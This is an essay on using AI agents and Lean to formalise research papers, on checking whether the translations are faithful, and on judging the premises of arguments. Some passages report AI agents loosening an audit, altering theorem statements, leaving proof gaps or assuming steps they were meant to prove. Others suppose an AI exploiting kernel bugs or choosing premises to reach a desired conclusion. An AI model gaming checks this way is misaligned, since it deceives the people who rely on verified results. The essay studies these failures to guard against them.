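The agent puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, in one short file. In principle a person only has to read that file, because Lean checks the rest. For a paper on surge pricing for drivers, this means reading 36 statements instead of 142,948 lines of code.

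A person had reviewed only 10 of the 704 statements in the 20 finished papers. All 10 were in one paper on rating systems, whose formal version is only 680 lines long. Garg writes that he has completed the AI and Lean parts of the process but not the expensive human part, and he expects most users to let a language model check the translations.

The human part is hard to staff because it requires people who can read Lean, and most of the researchers Garg has in mind can't. The following figures cover only the machine part. By 5 June, with 13 papers finished and about five in progress, the agents had used nearly 23 billion tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text. At list prices that would have cost $16,416, or about $900 a paper. Garg used a subscription that normally costs $200 a month, which OpenAI gave him for free. One paper uses about a week's allowance, so a paying subscriber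 would spend roughly $50 on it.

### Definitions behind a short statement

According to one theorem in the rating-systems paper, a squared bias is a convex function of a product's quality. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The Lean statement is a few lines long, but it uses the name `JensenConvex`, whose definition is in another file. If the agent had mistakenly imposed the condition only when the two points are the same, every function would count as convex, and the Lean statement would look the same.

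Garg gives another example, a definition of Thompson sampling, which is a way to choose among options when you are unsure how good they are. You draw one possible set of qualities at random from your beliefs and pick the option that is best under that draw. Garg admits that he can't easily tell whether the agent's Lean definition matches this. The definition is narrower than the usual idea in two ways. It represents beliefs with Mathlib's type `PMF`, which allows only discrete distributions and so excludes the bell curves people often use. It also makes the choice between tied options a fixed function of the qualities drawn, so someone who breaks ties by tossing a coin may not count as using Thompson sampling. The restrictions may not matter for a particular paper, but only a reader who knows Lean would notice them.

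In a separate project, also called EconCSLib, a human expert in Lean writes the main definitions and statements by contrast, and AI helps with the proofs. Its library should be more trustworthy, but it can't grow as quickly. Garg has since renamed his own project. The *AppliedModelingLib* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, advises human readers to read a validation report and a memo about changes and added assumptions before the file of Lean statements. The agent generates the report, so a reader who stops there has only the agent's account of its own work.

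A review can also go out of date. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function `clamp` that moves a number into an interval. Given 7 and the empty interval from 5 to 0, the function returns 5, but after a small change to its definition it returns 0. Every theorem about `clamp` still passes with the same wording, although it is now about a different function. The team looked for such changes in 229 pairs of successive revisions of Mathlib files. Of 12,898 theorems, 118 had changed in a way that called for another look, and 78 of those had the same text as before.

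Che and colleagues note that EconCSLib marks a review as out of date when the reviewed statement changes, while their own tool also tracks the definitions the statement depends on. So a change to the definition of `JensenConvex` would apparently not mark EconCSLib's existing reviews as out of date.

### When the printed claim is slightly wrong

Sometimes a faithful translation cannot be proved because the printed claim is false in some small way. According to one theorem in the rating-systems paper, a variance strictly decreases. But if every buyer gives a product a good rating, the variance is already zero and cannot decrease. The formal version therefore adds the premise that the chance of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1.

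In another paper, a printed bound appears to lack a factor of 2. Lean accepted a corrected bound, which is still strong enough for the paper's main result. Garg also found true theorems with incorrect proofs, which the agent replaced, and steps so vague that the agent had to find another route. He had found no fatal mistakes. He is unsure whether to publish corrections for such slips, because if everybody did, there might be far too many to read.

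Someone has to decide whether each change matches what the author meant. Lu and colleagues set up a procedure for this when they formalised their hundred-page proof in quantum complexity. Whenever the paper and the Lean version disagreed, an agent wrote a note describing the problem, a proposed correction and its consequences for later results. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper or repair the formalisation. Of the 25 notes, some led to corrections of the published error bounds, and others exposed the agents' mistakes.

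People can be wrong about faithfulness too. Che and colleagues tested their tool on formal statements that human reviewers had already labelled. The tool flagged two versions of a textbook exercise that the reviewers had judged faithful. Both versions are false for n = 0, a value that the reference formalisation excludes.

### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often Lean translations that compile also keep the meaning of the original statement. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from graduate-level mathematics. According to Che and colleagues' summary, 87.2% of the translations compiled but only 57.7% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled had a different meaning from the original.

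Human reviewers also checked the automatic verdicts behind this kind of figure. They confirmed 95.7% of the acceptances but only 77% to 81% of the rejections, so the automatic test was too strict. If these error rates hold for all 227 statements, about 61% of the translations were faithful.

That is far too low for a reader who relies only on the formal version. If the premises are 60% likely to be true and the derivation on paper is 95% likely to be correct, replacing the paper derivation with an unreviewed translation with this error rate lowers the chance of a sound argument from 57% to about 40%.

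Newer models may do better, and an agent that spends days on one paper can correct mistakes that a single attempt would leave. But most tests use isolated statements. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier measures of faithfulness ignored whether definitions match, and *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) evaluates whole projects because large formalisations also depend on how their parts fit together. Papers in economics and physics define many of their own terms, so their error rate could be higher or lower than the rate for the 227 statements.

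### Language models as judges

Garg checks translations with a back-translation test:

- A language model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language.
- Another model, also without context, compares the result with the statement in the paper and decides whether the two are equivalent.

The model that reads the Lean code isn't given the paper's wording, so it can't repeat it. But it may rely on names rather than definitions. Given `JensenConvex`, it would probably write "convex", however that name is defined. Checking statements one at a time also missed changes in meaning from one statement to the next, so Garg added an audit of the connections between them. He warns that the same kind of agent both translates and judges, so the judge may make the same mistakes as the translator.

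An automatic check stops anyone from declaring a paper finished until the judge has passed it. The judge's approval of the 20 finished papers is therefore little evidence of how many statements are wrong.

Che and colleagues tested a judge that used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B and found that it gave the right verdict on 84.5% of about 1,500 statements. It rejected 87% of the unfaithful statements and about 20% of the faithful ones. It did worse on graduate-level mathematics, where it rejected 78 of 143 statements and only 40 of those rejections were correct.

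Such a judge is less reliable when an agent can keep trying. If each unfaithful version has a 13% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 34% for three versions and 75% for ten. These figures are pessimistic, because a rejection may lead the agent to a faithful version before an unfaithful one passes, and Garg's judge uses a different model. Still, a project should record how many attempts each statement needed, because a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

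One can tell a model to find something wrong with a statement instead of asking whether it looks right. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on specifications for software repairs, assigns AI auditors to attack each specification. Some look for steps where the verified model differs from the real program, and others try to show that the specification is too weak. Mechanical checks had already tested whether the specifications were consistent and fitted the existing software, but those checks could not show whether a specification matched what the user wanted.

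### Premises that cannot all hold

*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) reports a vacuous theorem that passed every automatic check. The theorem concerned call options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. One can value an option by assuming the share price moves up or down in each of n steps. As n grows, this value approaches the one given by the Black–Scholes formula.

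The Lean theorem assumed that the model allows no riskless profit for any number of steps n, including n = 0. In the standard version, each step multiplies or divides the share price by e^(σ√(T/n)), where σ is the share's volatility and T is the time until the option expires. Riskless profits are impossible only if the factor by which a safe investment grows in one step lies strictly between e^(−σ√(T/n)) and e^(σ√(T/n)). Lean's library defines T/0 as zero, so for n = 0 both factors equal 1 and no number lies strictly between them. The premise could therefore never be true, and the theorem did not apply to any option.

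An earlier version of the paper described this result as checked end to end. A review found the mistake, and the theorem now requires the premise only when n is above 0.

The test for this fault is to find one case that satisfies all the premises. For the vaccination theorem, R0 = 3 and e = 0.8 would do. Coelho's library now contains a proof that the repaired premise holds whenever |r|√T < σ, which is true for an interest rate r of 5%, a volatility σ of 20% and a term T of one year.

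One case that satisfies a theorem's premises shows that the theorem is not vacuous, but the premises may still exclude the case you care about. If the volatility is 2%, for example, the repaired premise fails for every n from 1 to 6. The theorem then doesn't apply, even though its conclusion is only about what happens as n becomes large.

A computer can also look directly for contradictions among a theorem's premises. Che and colleagues' tool replaces the theorem's conclusion with a plain falsehood and tries to prove it. If it succeeds, the premises contradict each other, but they may do so even if it fails.

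*Vero* (2026) used a similar search while preparing a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software. It found and repaired 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 sets that the team eventually released. Some were impossible to satisfy, and others were false of the reference program. One group was false because it omitted the condition that two lists have the same length. In another set, two specifications contradicted each other, although neither looked wrong on its own.

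### Statements that ask for too little

A theorem can also be true of real cases and still prove less than the original. In Lu and colleagues' project, one lemma was supposed to produce projectors, which represent idealised yes-or-no measurements. The projectors had to be close to a given measurement and act on the same mathematical space. A trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space satisfied an early Lean version of the lemma. The proof compiled, but the next stage of the argument could not use the result.

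You can test a formal statement by looking for an object that satisfies it but shouldn't, as 1 and 14 satisfied Smith's first specification for factoring 14. You can test a definition by proving that it includes one object it should include and excludes one it should exclude.

*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* applies this test to a premise about trust. It concerns the stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all hunt a stag together, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing. For example, each of two hunters might get 4 if they catch the stag together and 3 from hunting hares. A mechanism could send both after the stag if both commit to it, and both after hares otherwise. Committing is then never worse than refusing, because it brings 4 instead of 3 if the other hunter commits, and both choices bring 3 if the other refuses.

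The Lean theorem covers every game with two or more players and this ordering of payoffs. It assumes that an outside service reports the players' intentions truthfully. The Lean files state this requirement separately and give one example that meets it and one that doesn't, which shows that it can be met and can be violated. The early version of Douglas's postulate H6 would have failed this test, because nothing could violate it. But the examples can't show whether a real commitment service is truthful.

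### Steps that reappear as premises

The agents used by Garg and those used by Lu and colleagues sometimes assumed a step that they were supposed to prove. Lu and colleagues wrote programs to find these assumptions. One flagged hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion, and another looked for names that agents tended to give to unproved steps. When the team later ran the second program on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May 2026 and none in the version from 11 May, the day the program became part of the automatic checks. Removing the assumptions raised the number of explicit gaps from one to ten, which made the project look less complete, but the agents closed those gaps by 23 May.

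Such programs recognise only familiar patterns. Deleting a hypothesis and rerunning the proof doesn't help either, since the proof will usually fail whether the hypothesis was a premise of the original argument or a step that the formal version assumes instead of proving. The reader has to check whether the original argument assumes or proves each hypothesis.

Coelho makes this easier by labelling all 804 results in the finance library. Of these, 766 are complete, 18 restate theorems from other libraries, and 20 are "reduced cores", which prove less than their names suggest. Reservoir's *formal-mathfin* page gives 19 reduced cores in its summary but lists 20 further down, and the categories add up to 804 only with 20.

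Eleven of the 20 don't derive their conclusion. One of them concerns Brownian motion, the jagged random path that many financial models use for prices. According to a classical theorem, the path almost surely has no well-defined slope at any point. The Lean version assumes an object with this property and then concludes that the object has it. Of the other nine, three rest on a named hypothesis that nobody has yet proved in the library, and six prove special cases.

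The labels record Coelho's own judgement, with some automatic support, such as a rule that a result can't count as complete if its proof merely unfolds a definition. But Coelho has had to correct several earlier descriptions. The paper's previous version presented a formula shared by life insurance and credit risk as a link between two independently developed definitions, but both definitions used the same underlying function, so the link held by definition. The Lean theorem was correct, and the mistake was in its English description.

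### What routine audits catch

Many projects now run an axiom audit whenever somebody changes the code. The game-theory project fixes the permitted axioms for all 56 of its declarations, and the build fails if any declaration starts to depend on something else. Coelho does the same for 1,111 definitions and theorems. This matters because one library the finance project uses contains unfinished proofs, and the audit shows that none of the audited results depends on them.

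People have to protect the audit as well as the proofs. In Lu and colleagues' project, an agent once loosened an audit and was caught.

Che and colleagues altered 50 theorems, making most of them false, and asked an AI agent to prove them without changing the statements. In 13 of 200 attempts, the agent returned a file that either changed the statement or left a gap in the proof. Their tool rejected all 13. This kind of check works well because a computer only has to compare the new statement with an approved one, but the comparison doesn't show whether the person who approved the statement understood it.

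Automatic tests are much worse at finding unfaithful statements. Che and colleagues ran theirs on 1,527 labelled statements, about 900 of which were unfaithful. Searching for counterexamples and contradictory premises flagged 47 statements. Of these, 45 were labelled unfaithful, only about 5% of all the unfaithful statements. Also flagging unnecessary hypotheses raised the share to 8% but produced more false alarms. The tests missed statements that were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, such as a claim with its quantifiers in the wrong order. Somebody has to compare the Lean version with the original to find those.

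### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks rely on the kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July, a malicious program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

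The other bug was more serious, because it worked even against comparator. According to Lean's (2026) release notes for 28 July, the kernel did not fully check certain nested data types, so a malicious program could get it to accept any theorem. Ramana Kumar discovered the problem. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both programs, and promised to invest in more independent checkers.

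An ordinary mistake in a proof would be unlikely to trigger either bug. But an AI system rewarded for any proof that the kernel accepts might conceivably find such a bug by itself, which is a good reason to use several checkers. Anyone can rerun an old proof with the corrected kernel to find out whether it depended on one of these bugs, but this would not reveal a mistranslated theorem, because its proof would pass again.

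## Whether premises are easier to judge once they stand alone

Once a proof assistant has accepted a derivation and experts have found that the formal statement matches the original argument, the reader has a list of premises. The list is easier to read than a paper with the premises scattered through it, but deciding whether each premise is true, or close enough to the truth, may be as hard as before.

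### Five kinds of premise

How hard it is depends partly on the kind of premise:

| Kind of premise | Example | How people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | One case of an infection leads to three others when everyone is susceptible | Repeat the measurement, and ask whether it applies to the population in question |
| Established law | A pendulum obeys Newton's laws | Check that the case lies within the range where people have tested the law |
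| Idealisation | The pendulum swings through a tiny angle | Work out how much the conclusion changes if the premise is slightly false |
| Behavioural assumption | Bidders choose the honest bid when it is never worse | Watch what people do, preferably under the rules in question |
| Value judgement | Radio licences should go to whoever values them most | Ask whether the people affected agree |

Value judgements should benefit most from a list of premises, because readers can reject one without doing any research. But they often look like technical settings. When researchers compare a new medical treatment with the usual one, they conventionally accept a 5% risk of adopting a new treatment that is no better, and a 10% to 20% risk of rejecting one that is better. The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that the theory of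 statistical tests gives no reason for these figures. The figures also don't depend on how much patients would lose from each mistake. In a Lean file, the 5% would be a number in a definition, and few readers would recognise it as a judgement about patients' welfare.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, ranks assumptions by how far an auditor can trust them. He uses Lean to check the calculations around a language model, for example in a tool that splits a medical recommendation into separate claims and compares each with retrieved documents. From most to least trusted, his four tiers are:

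- Lean's three standard axioms.
- Theorems of ordinary mathematics that nobody has yet connected to the Lean files.
- Assumptions from cryptography, such as that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
- Judgements by a language model or a human expert, such as that a document supports a claim.

All five kinds of premise in the table would fall into the last tier, so the ranking doesn't help anyone choose between them. Koomullil expects programmers to eventually replace the second and third tiers with proofs, which seems too hopeful for the third. Writing the fingerprint algorithm in Lean doesn't prove that nobody can find two different files with the same fingerprint. Such files must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints.

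He is more useful on checking the last tier of assumptions, which he says mathematics can never remove. His files contain five such assumptions, and for each he specifies the evidence an auditor should ask for and the inputs it covers. For instance, the assumption that a model correctly judges whether a document supports a claim needs a comparison of the model's answers with experts' answers on documents from the same field. The comparison should be repeated every month and whenever the model or the documents change.

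Stating a condition separately also allowed Koomullil to measure how often it holds. One of his certificates concerns the lists of numbers that search software uses to represent the meaning of a text. The certificate is useful only if a change of meaning alters these numbers more than a rewording does. This condition held for only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but for at least 98% of long paragraphs.

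The ranking leaves out definitions, however. Koomullil's certificates for the actions of AI agents depend on no axioms, so they would rank first. But in his test, software based on them blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions he had inserted, because the written conditions for a safe action didn't cover the rest. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28%, and his target was 95%.

### What each premise adds to a conclusion

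The best case for separating premises comes from a method in Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). You first work out what the data imply with no further premises, then add premises one at a time and see how the conclusion changes.

Suppose a council asks all 1,000 residents of a village whether they want a swimming pool. Only 800 answer, and 400 of them say yes. If everyone who didn't answer is against the pool, 40% of the village wants it. If they are all in favour, 60% does. In general, if a share x of the silent residents is in favour, the share for the whole village is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2x, or 0.4 + 0.2x.

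| Premise about the 200 who did not answer | Share of the village in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 40% to 60% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them are in favour | 46% to 54% |
| They are at least as keen as those who answered | 50% to 60% |
| They are exactly as keen as those who answered | 50% |

Lean could check every row. A reader can pick the strongest premise they believe and see what follows from it. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The premise in the last row gives an exact answer, but nothing in the survey could refute it, because the survey contains no information about the residents who did not respond. A bigger village with the same response rate would have the same problem.

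The council may be able to decide without knowing what the silent residents think. Suppose the pool breaks even if 45% of residents want it, and each percentage point above or below that means a gain or loss of €10,000. The council could lose up to €50,000 if it builds the pool, and miss a gain of up to €150,000 if it doesn't. Manski favours the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, which here is building the pool.

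Real surveys can depend far more on such premises. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump.

| Premise about those who did not respond | Best estimate for Trump | Possible error |
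|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as those who did | 54.4% | ±1.3 points |
| They are up to 10 points less favourable to Trump | 49.5% | ±5.1 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 points |

The last column gives the typical size of the error in the worst case each premise allows. For the first row, the usual 95% margin would be 2.5 points. Trump is clearly ahead in that row, but a modest change to the premise removes his lead. Adding respondents wouldn't fix this unless the response rate also rose.

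The last row may be far too cautious. William Cochran, who helped to propose a worst-case calculation of this kind in 1954, later decided that the results were too large to be useful. People also know more about silent voters than the last row assumes, because an election shows how they vote if they turn out, and polls don't usually miss by 49 points. But this evidence supports one of the middle rows rather than the first. Dominitz and Manski cite a 2018 review that found that actual errors had always been well above the stated margins.

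Separating the premises can also show what a dispute is about. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes his study with Daniel Nagin of young offenders in Utah. Judges had sent some to residential institutions and assigned the others to treatment in the community. Criminologists disagreed about whether confinement made young people more likely to reoffend.

Suppose, to simplify, that judges confine 10 offenders out of 100 and that 8 of them reoffend, as do 54 of the other 90. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people under the other sentence, so the result depends on how judges choose:

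| Premise about judges | Number who would reoffend if nobody were confined | Number who would reoffend if everybody were confined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 to 64 | 8 to 98 |
| They give each offender the sentence that makes reoffending less likely | 62 to 64 | 62 to 98 |
| They confine the offenders who are at higher risk under either sentence | 60 to 64 | 8 to 80 |

In the second row, confining everybody can't reduce reoffending and might increase it a lot. In the third row, it might reduce reoffending a lot, but it might also increase it. Manski and Nagin found the same reversal in the Utah data, where the results weighed against confinement under their first model of judges and in favour of it under their second.

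This is progress, because people can ask judges how they choose sentences or read the reasons they give. The answer may still be unhelpful, since judges could do some of each or mistakenly believe that they reduce reoffending.

Many advisers doubt that policymakers want any of this. When Manski presented his first results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski replies that most people give sensible answers when researchers ask them for probabilities. He also notes that the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as ranges since 1996, and that British ministries must give upper and lower limits for the costs and benefits of a new law. Those examples show that governments can publish ranges, but not that ministers use them well.

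### Premises that face the evidence together

The survey is an easy case because it has only one doubtful premise. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from several premises together, so a false prediction means that at least one premise is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. According to Manski, economists find the idea so obvious that they rarely discuss it.

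Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was not moving as Newton's law of gravity and the list of known planets implied. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the list was incomplete and calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and he again proposed an unknown planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915.

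Even with a complete list of premises, Le Verrier would have had to decide which one to give up by how plausible each had seemed beforehand. If you are 95% sure of Newton's law of gravitation and 70% sure that the list of known planets is complete, and your reasons for each are independent, then after a failed prediction you should be 85% sure of the law and only 10% sure of the list. This is a reasonable way to spread the blame, and it correctly points to a missing planet for Uranus, but it also does so for Mercury, where the law was at fault.

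Separating the premises helps people plan the next test. An astronomer can look for an undetected planet, or check whether the same law works for other orbits. But the formal list may leave out premises that matter to the test. A theorem about orbits doesn't need to assume that the telescope was properly aligned, yet a misaligned telescope can make a true premise of the theorem look false.

### When a nearly true premise gives the wrong answer

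Idealisations are false by definition, so a reader needs to know whether the conclusion still holds despite the error. Examining the premise alone may not show this.

Suppose many shops sell the same lamp. It costs them €4, and every customer would pay up to €10 for it. If customers can compare prices for free, the shops undercut each other until the price is €4. Now suppose going to another shop costs a customer 10 cents in time and bus fares. If all the other shops charge €4, one shop can charge €4.05, because a customer already inside would have to spend 10 cents to save 5. The same reasoning works at every price below €10, so the only stable price is €10.

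The economist Peter Diamond published this argument in 1971. Most people would accept "comparing prices is free" as a harmless simplification if the true cost were 10 cents, but the simplification changes the predicted price by €6. The second model is not necessarily more realistic, because competition can return if some customers enjoy comparing prices. Lean would accept a theorem about either model, and neither theorem would show that the other model predicts a different price.

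People can avoid this problem by proving a more general theorem. If the cost of visiting another shop is a variable, the theorem shows that the price jumps as soon as the cost rises above zero. For surveys, the general theorem shows that the error in the conclusion equals the share of people who didn't answer times the error in the premise about them. If the people who didn't answer differ from those who did by 10 points, the village survey is wrong by 2 points and the *New York Times* poll by 9.9.

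Here a checked derivation makes the premise easier to judge. With the general theorem, you only have to say how different people who ignore pollsters might be from people who answer them. You don't have to assume that the two groups are exactly alike, which nobody believes. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest something similar for physics, where formal proofs could bound the difference between two approximate methods. As with the pendulum, though, an author has to choose to prove the more general theorem.

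### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) implies that readers shouldn't worry much about the list of premises. It argues that people should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, the usual formula for falling objects assumes a vacuum, and people learn by testing it that it works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Critics complained that economists treated people as selfish and as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", but Friedman thought such complaints were irrelevant unless the critics had a theory that predicted better.

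Milton Friedman compared the people in economic theory to expert billiard players. You can predict their shots by supposing that they solve the equations of motion in their heads. They don't, but they wouldn't be experts if they couldn't get roughly the same results some other way. One reader remembers in Evonomics being "dumbfounded" by this analogy in 1967.

The analogy holds as long as the table stays the same. If someone replaced the cloth with a slower one, a player who really solved equations would put in the new value for friction and play as well as before, but a real expert would probably leave the first few shots short. The false assumption that the expert solves equations would therefore give bad predictions on the new table, and no amount of success on the old one would have shown this.

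Policy arguments are often about changing the conditions people act under. When a government wants to know what people will do under a new tax or auction rule, the most relevant data don't exist yet. Friedman could reply that the predictions will be tested once the policy starts, but the government has to decide before then. It therefore has to examine the assumption itself and consider whether it would still work after the change.

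Friedman also accepted that several hypotheses may fit the evidence equally well. He thought the choice between them had to be "to some extent arbitrary", though simplicity and fruitfulness could guide it. Manski objects that Friedman never considered reporting what each hypothesis predicts. For the young offenders in Utah, Friedman's advice would mean picking one model of how judges decide and recommending whatever follows from it.

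The essay is hard to refute as a whole. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki calls it an "F-Mix", a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can put together several different positions. A weaker version seems right to me, namely that a false assumption is acceptable if it makes little difference to the question at hand. But somebody then has to show that this is so, and the author of a formal proof can help by proving how sensitive the conclusion is to the assumption.

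### Models that change colour

Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, attributes much bad advice in finance and economics to the idea that one shouldn't judge a model by its assumptions. He calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account, in which a chameleon starts as a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to refer to real things and whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would dismiss them at once.

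For example, suppose an economist assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week and proves that a higher income tax doesn't reduce how much people work. This is harmless as an exercise, and it might be a useful first step in a longer argument. Then a minister's briefing says that, according to economic theory, the tax won't reduce work. If somebody objects that people can change their hours, a defender of the model replies that all models simplify. The conclusion is now advice about a real tax, but the defender still judges the assumption as leniently as if it were part of an exercise.

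In a Lean version, the assumption of fixed hours would be a hypothesis or part of a definition, where anyone who opened the file could find it. That would help an economist reviewing the briefing, but not the minister, who never sees the file and could find the briefing more persuasive because it says "machine-checked". The original paper also stated the assumption openly, but someone left it out when quoting the conclusion.

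Pfleiderer wants models to pass through a "reality filter" before people use them for policy or even take them seriously enough to test. A reply, *Chameleon models in economics*, argues that economists should instead test such models rigorously against data wherever possible. Background knowledge can mislead, and a filter could exclude a strange model that happens to be right, but testing can't always replace the filter. Both models of the Utah judges were compatible with the same records, so choosing between them meant asking which described judges better. The tax model, by contrast, is easy to test because there are plenty of data on whether people's hours vary.

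### Premises chosen to reach a conclusion

An author can do worse than be careless by starting from a conclusion and looking for premises that imply it. Manski regards this as the mark of advocacy rather than science.

Suppose a railway line would cost €1 billion. A reasonable estimate is that 5 million passengers a year would each save half an hour, that an hour is worth €10 to them, and that the line would last 40 years. Ignoring interest, the benefits are also €1 billion. Now let two advocates change each number by 20%:

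| | Supporter | Central estimate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers a year | 6 million | 5 million | 4 million |
| Hours saved by each | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value of an hour | €12 | €10 | €8 |
| Years of use | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Total benefit | €2.07 billion | €1 billion | €0.41 billion |

Lean would accept both advocates' multiplication. A reader who judged the supporter's four numbers one at a time might accept them all, because none looks outrageous. But it is unlikely that all four would be so favourable. If each independently has a one in ten chance of being that high, the chance that all four are is one in 10,000. A list that leads readers to judge each premise separately could therefore make them worse at spotting the problem here.

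Readers can also choose which study to cite. In the 1990s two American research organisations estimated the cost of reducing cocaine consumption by 1%. RAND put it at $34 million through government-funded treatment and $783 million through efforts to control the drug in the countries that produce it. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that action in those countries would cost only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The director of national drug policy cited the first study in favour of treatment, and the chairman of a congressional subcommittee cited the second in favour of stopping shipments.

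An expert committee chaired by Manski decided that neither study was a sound basis for policy. Plausible changes to the RAND study's assumptions could reverse its main conclusions. The other study had assumed that interdiction caused every departure of cocaine prices from a smooth decline. The committee found these premises without a proof assistant, but finding them took a panel of specialists, and officials had already been quoting the results for years.

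Formalisation would do more against another technique, leaving a premise unstated and making opponents prove it false. When Friedman argued for school vouchers in 1955, he considered the objection that private schools might deepen class divisions. As Manski recounts, he wrote that "it is not at all clear" that they would, and cited no evidence. To derive the case for vouchers in Lean, he would have needed a hypothesis that private schools wouldn't deepen class divisions, or that it wouldn't matter if they did. His readers could then have asked him to support it.

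An AI system could search for convenient premises much faster than a person. It could propose a set, try to prove the desired conclusion, and change a premise whenever the proof failed. Training that rewarded conclusions its users liked would be enough to produce this behavior, even without any intention to deceive. A human advocate who works backwards from a conclusion may also make a mistake in the derivation, which critics can point to. The kernel rejects invalid derivations, so critics would have to object to the premises, which the system had selected for their plausibility.

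Knowing which way an author leans helps a reader judge the author's premises. In the late 1980s a congressional staffer, Scott Lilly, told Manski that he would rather read studies from think tanks with known views than from academics who might be concealing theirs, because he could allow for a bias he knew about. A reader may not know which way an AI system leans on a particular question, and the system may lean differently for different users.

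One defence is to make authors commit to their premises before they know what follows from them. Another is to ask a second person or AI system to find equally plausible premises that lead to the opposite conclusion. For the railway, this would take a few minutes. The critic can use a proof assistant too, and once both derivations have passed, the two sides can argue about passenger numbers instead of arithmetic.

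To test whether ordinary readers would judge premises better from a list, researchers could extend the experiment on certificates suggested earlier by giving some readers the premises as a list and others the same argument as prose. If 55% of the list readers and 40% of the prose readers found the false premise, about 170 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also include arguments like the railway supporter's, in which every premise is plausible but the combination is not, because a list might help readers find a false premise but mislead them about arguments of this kind.
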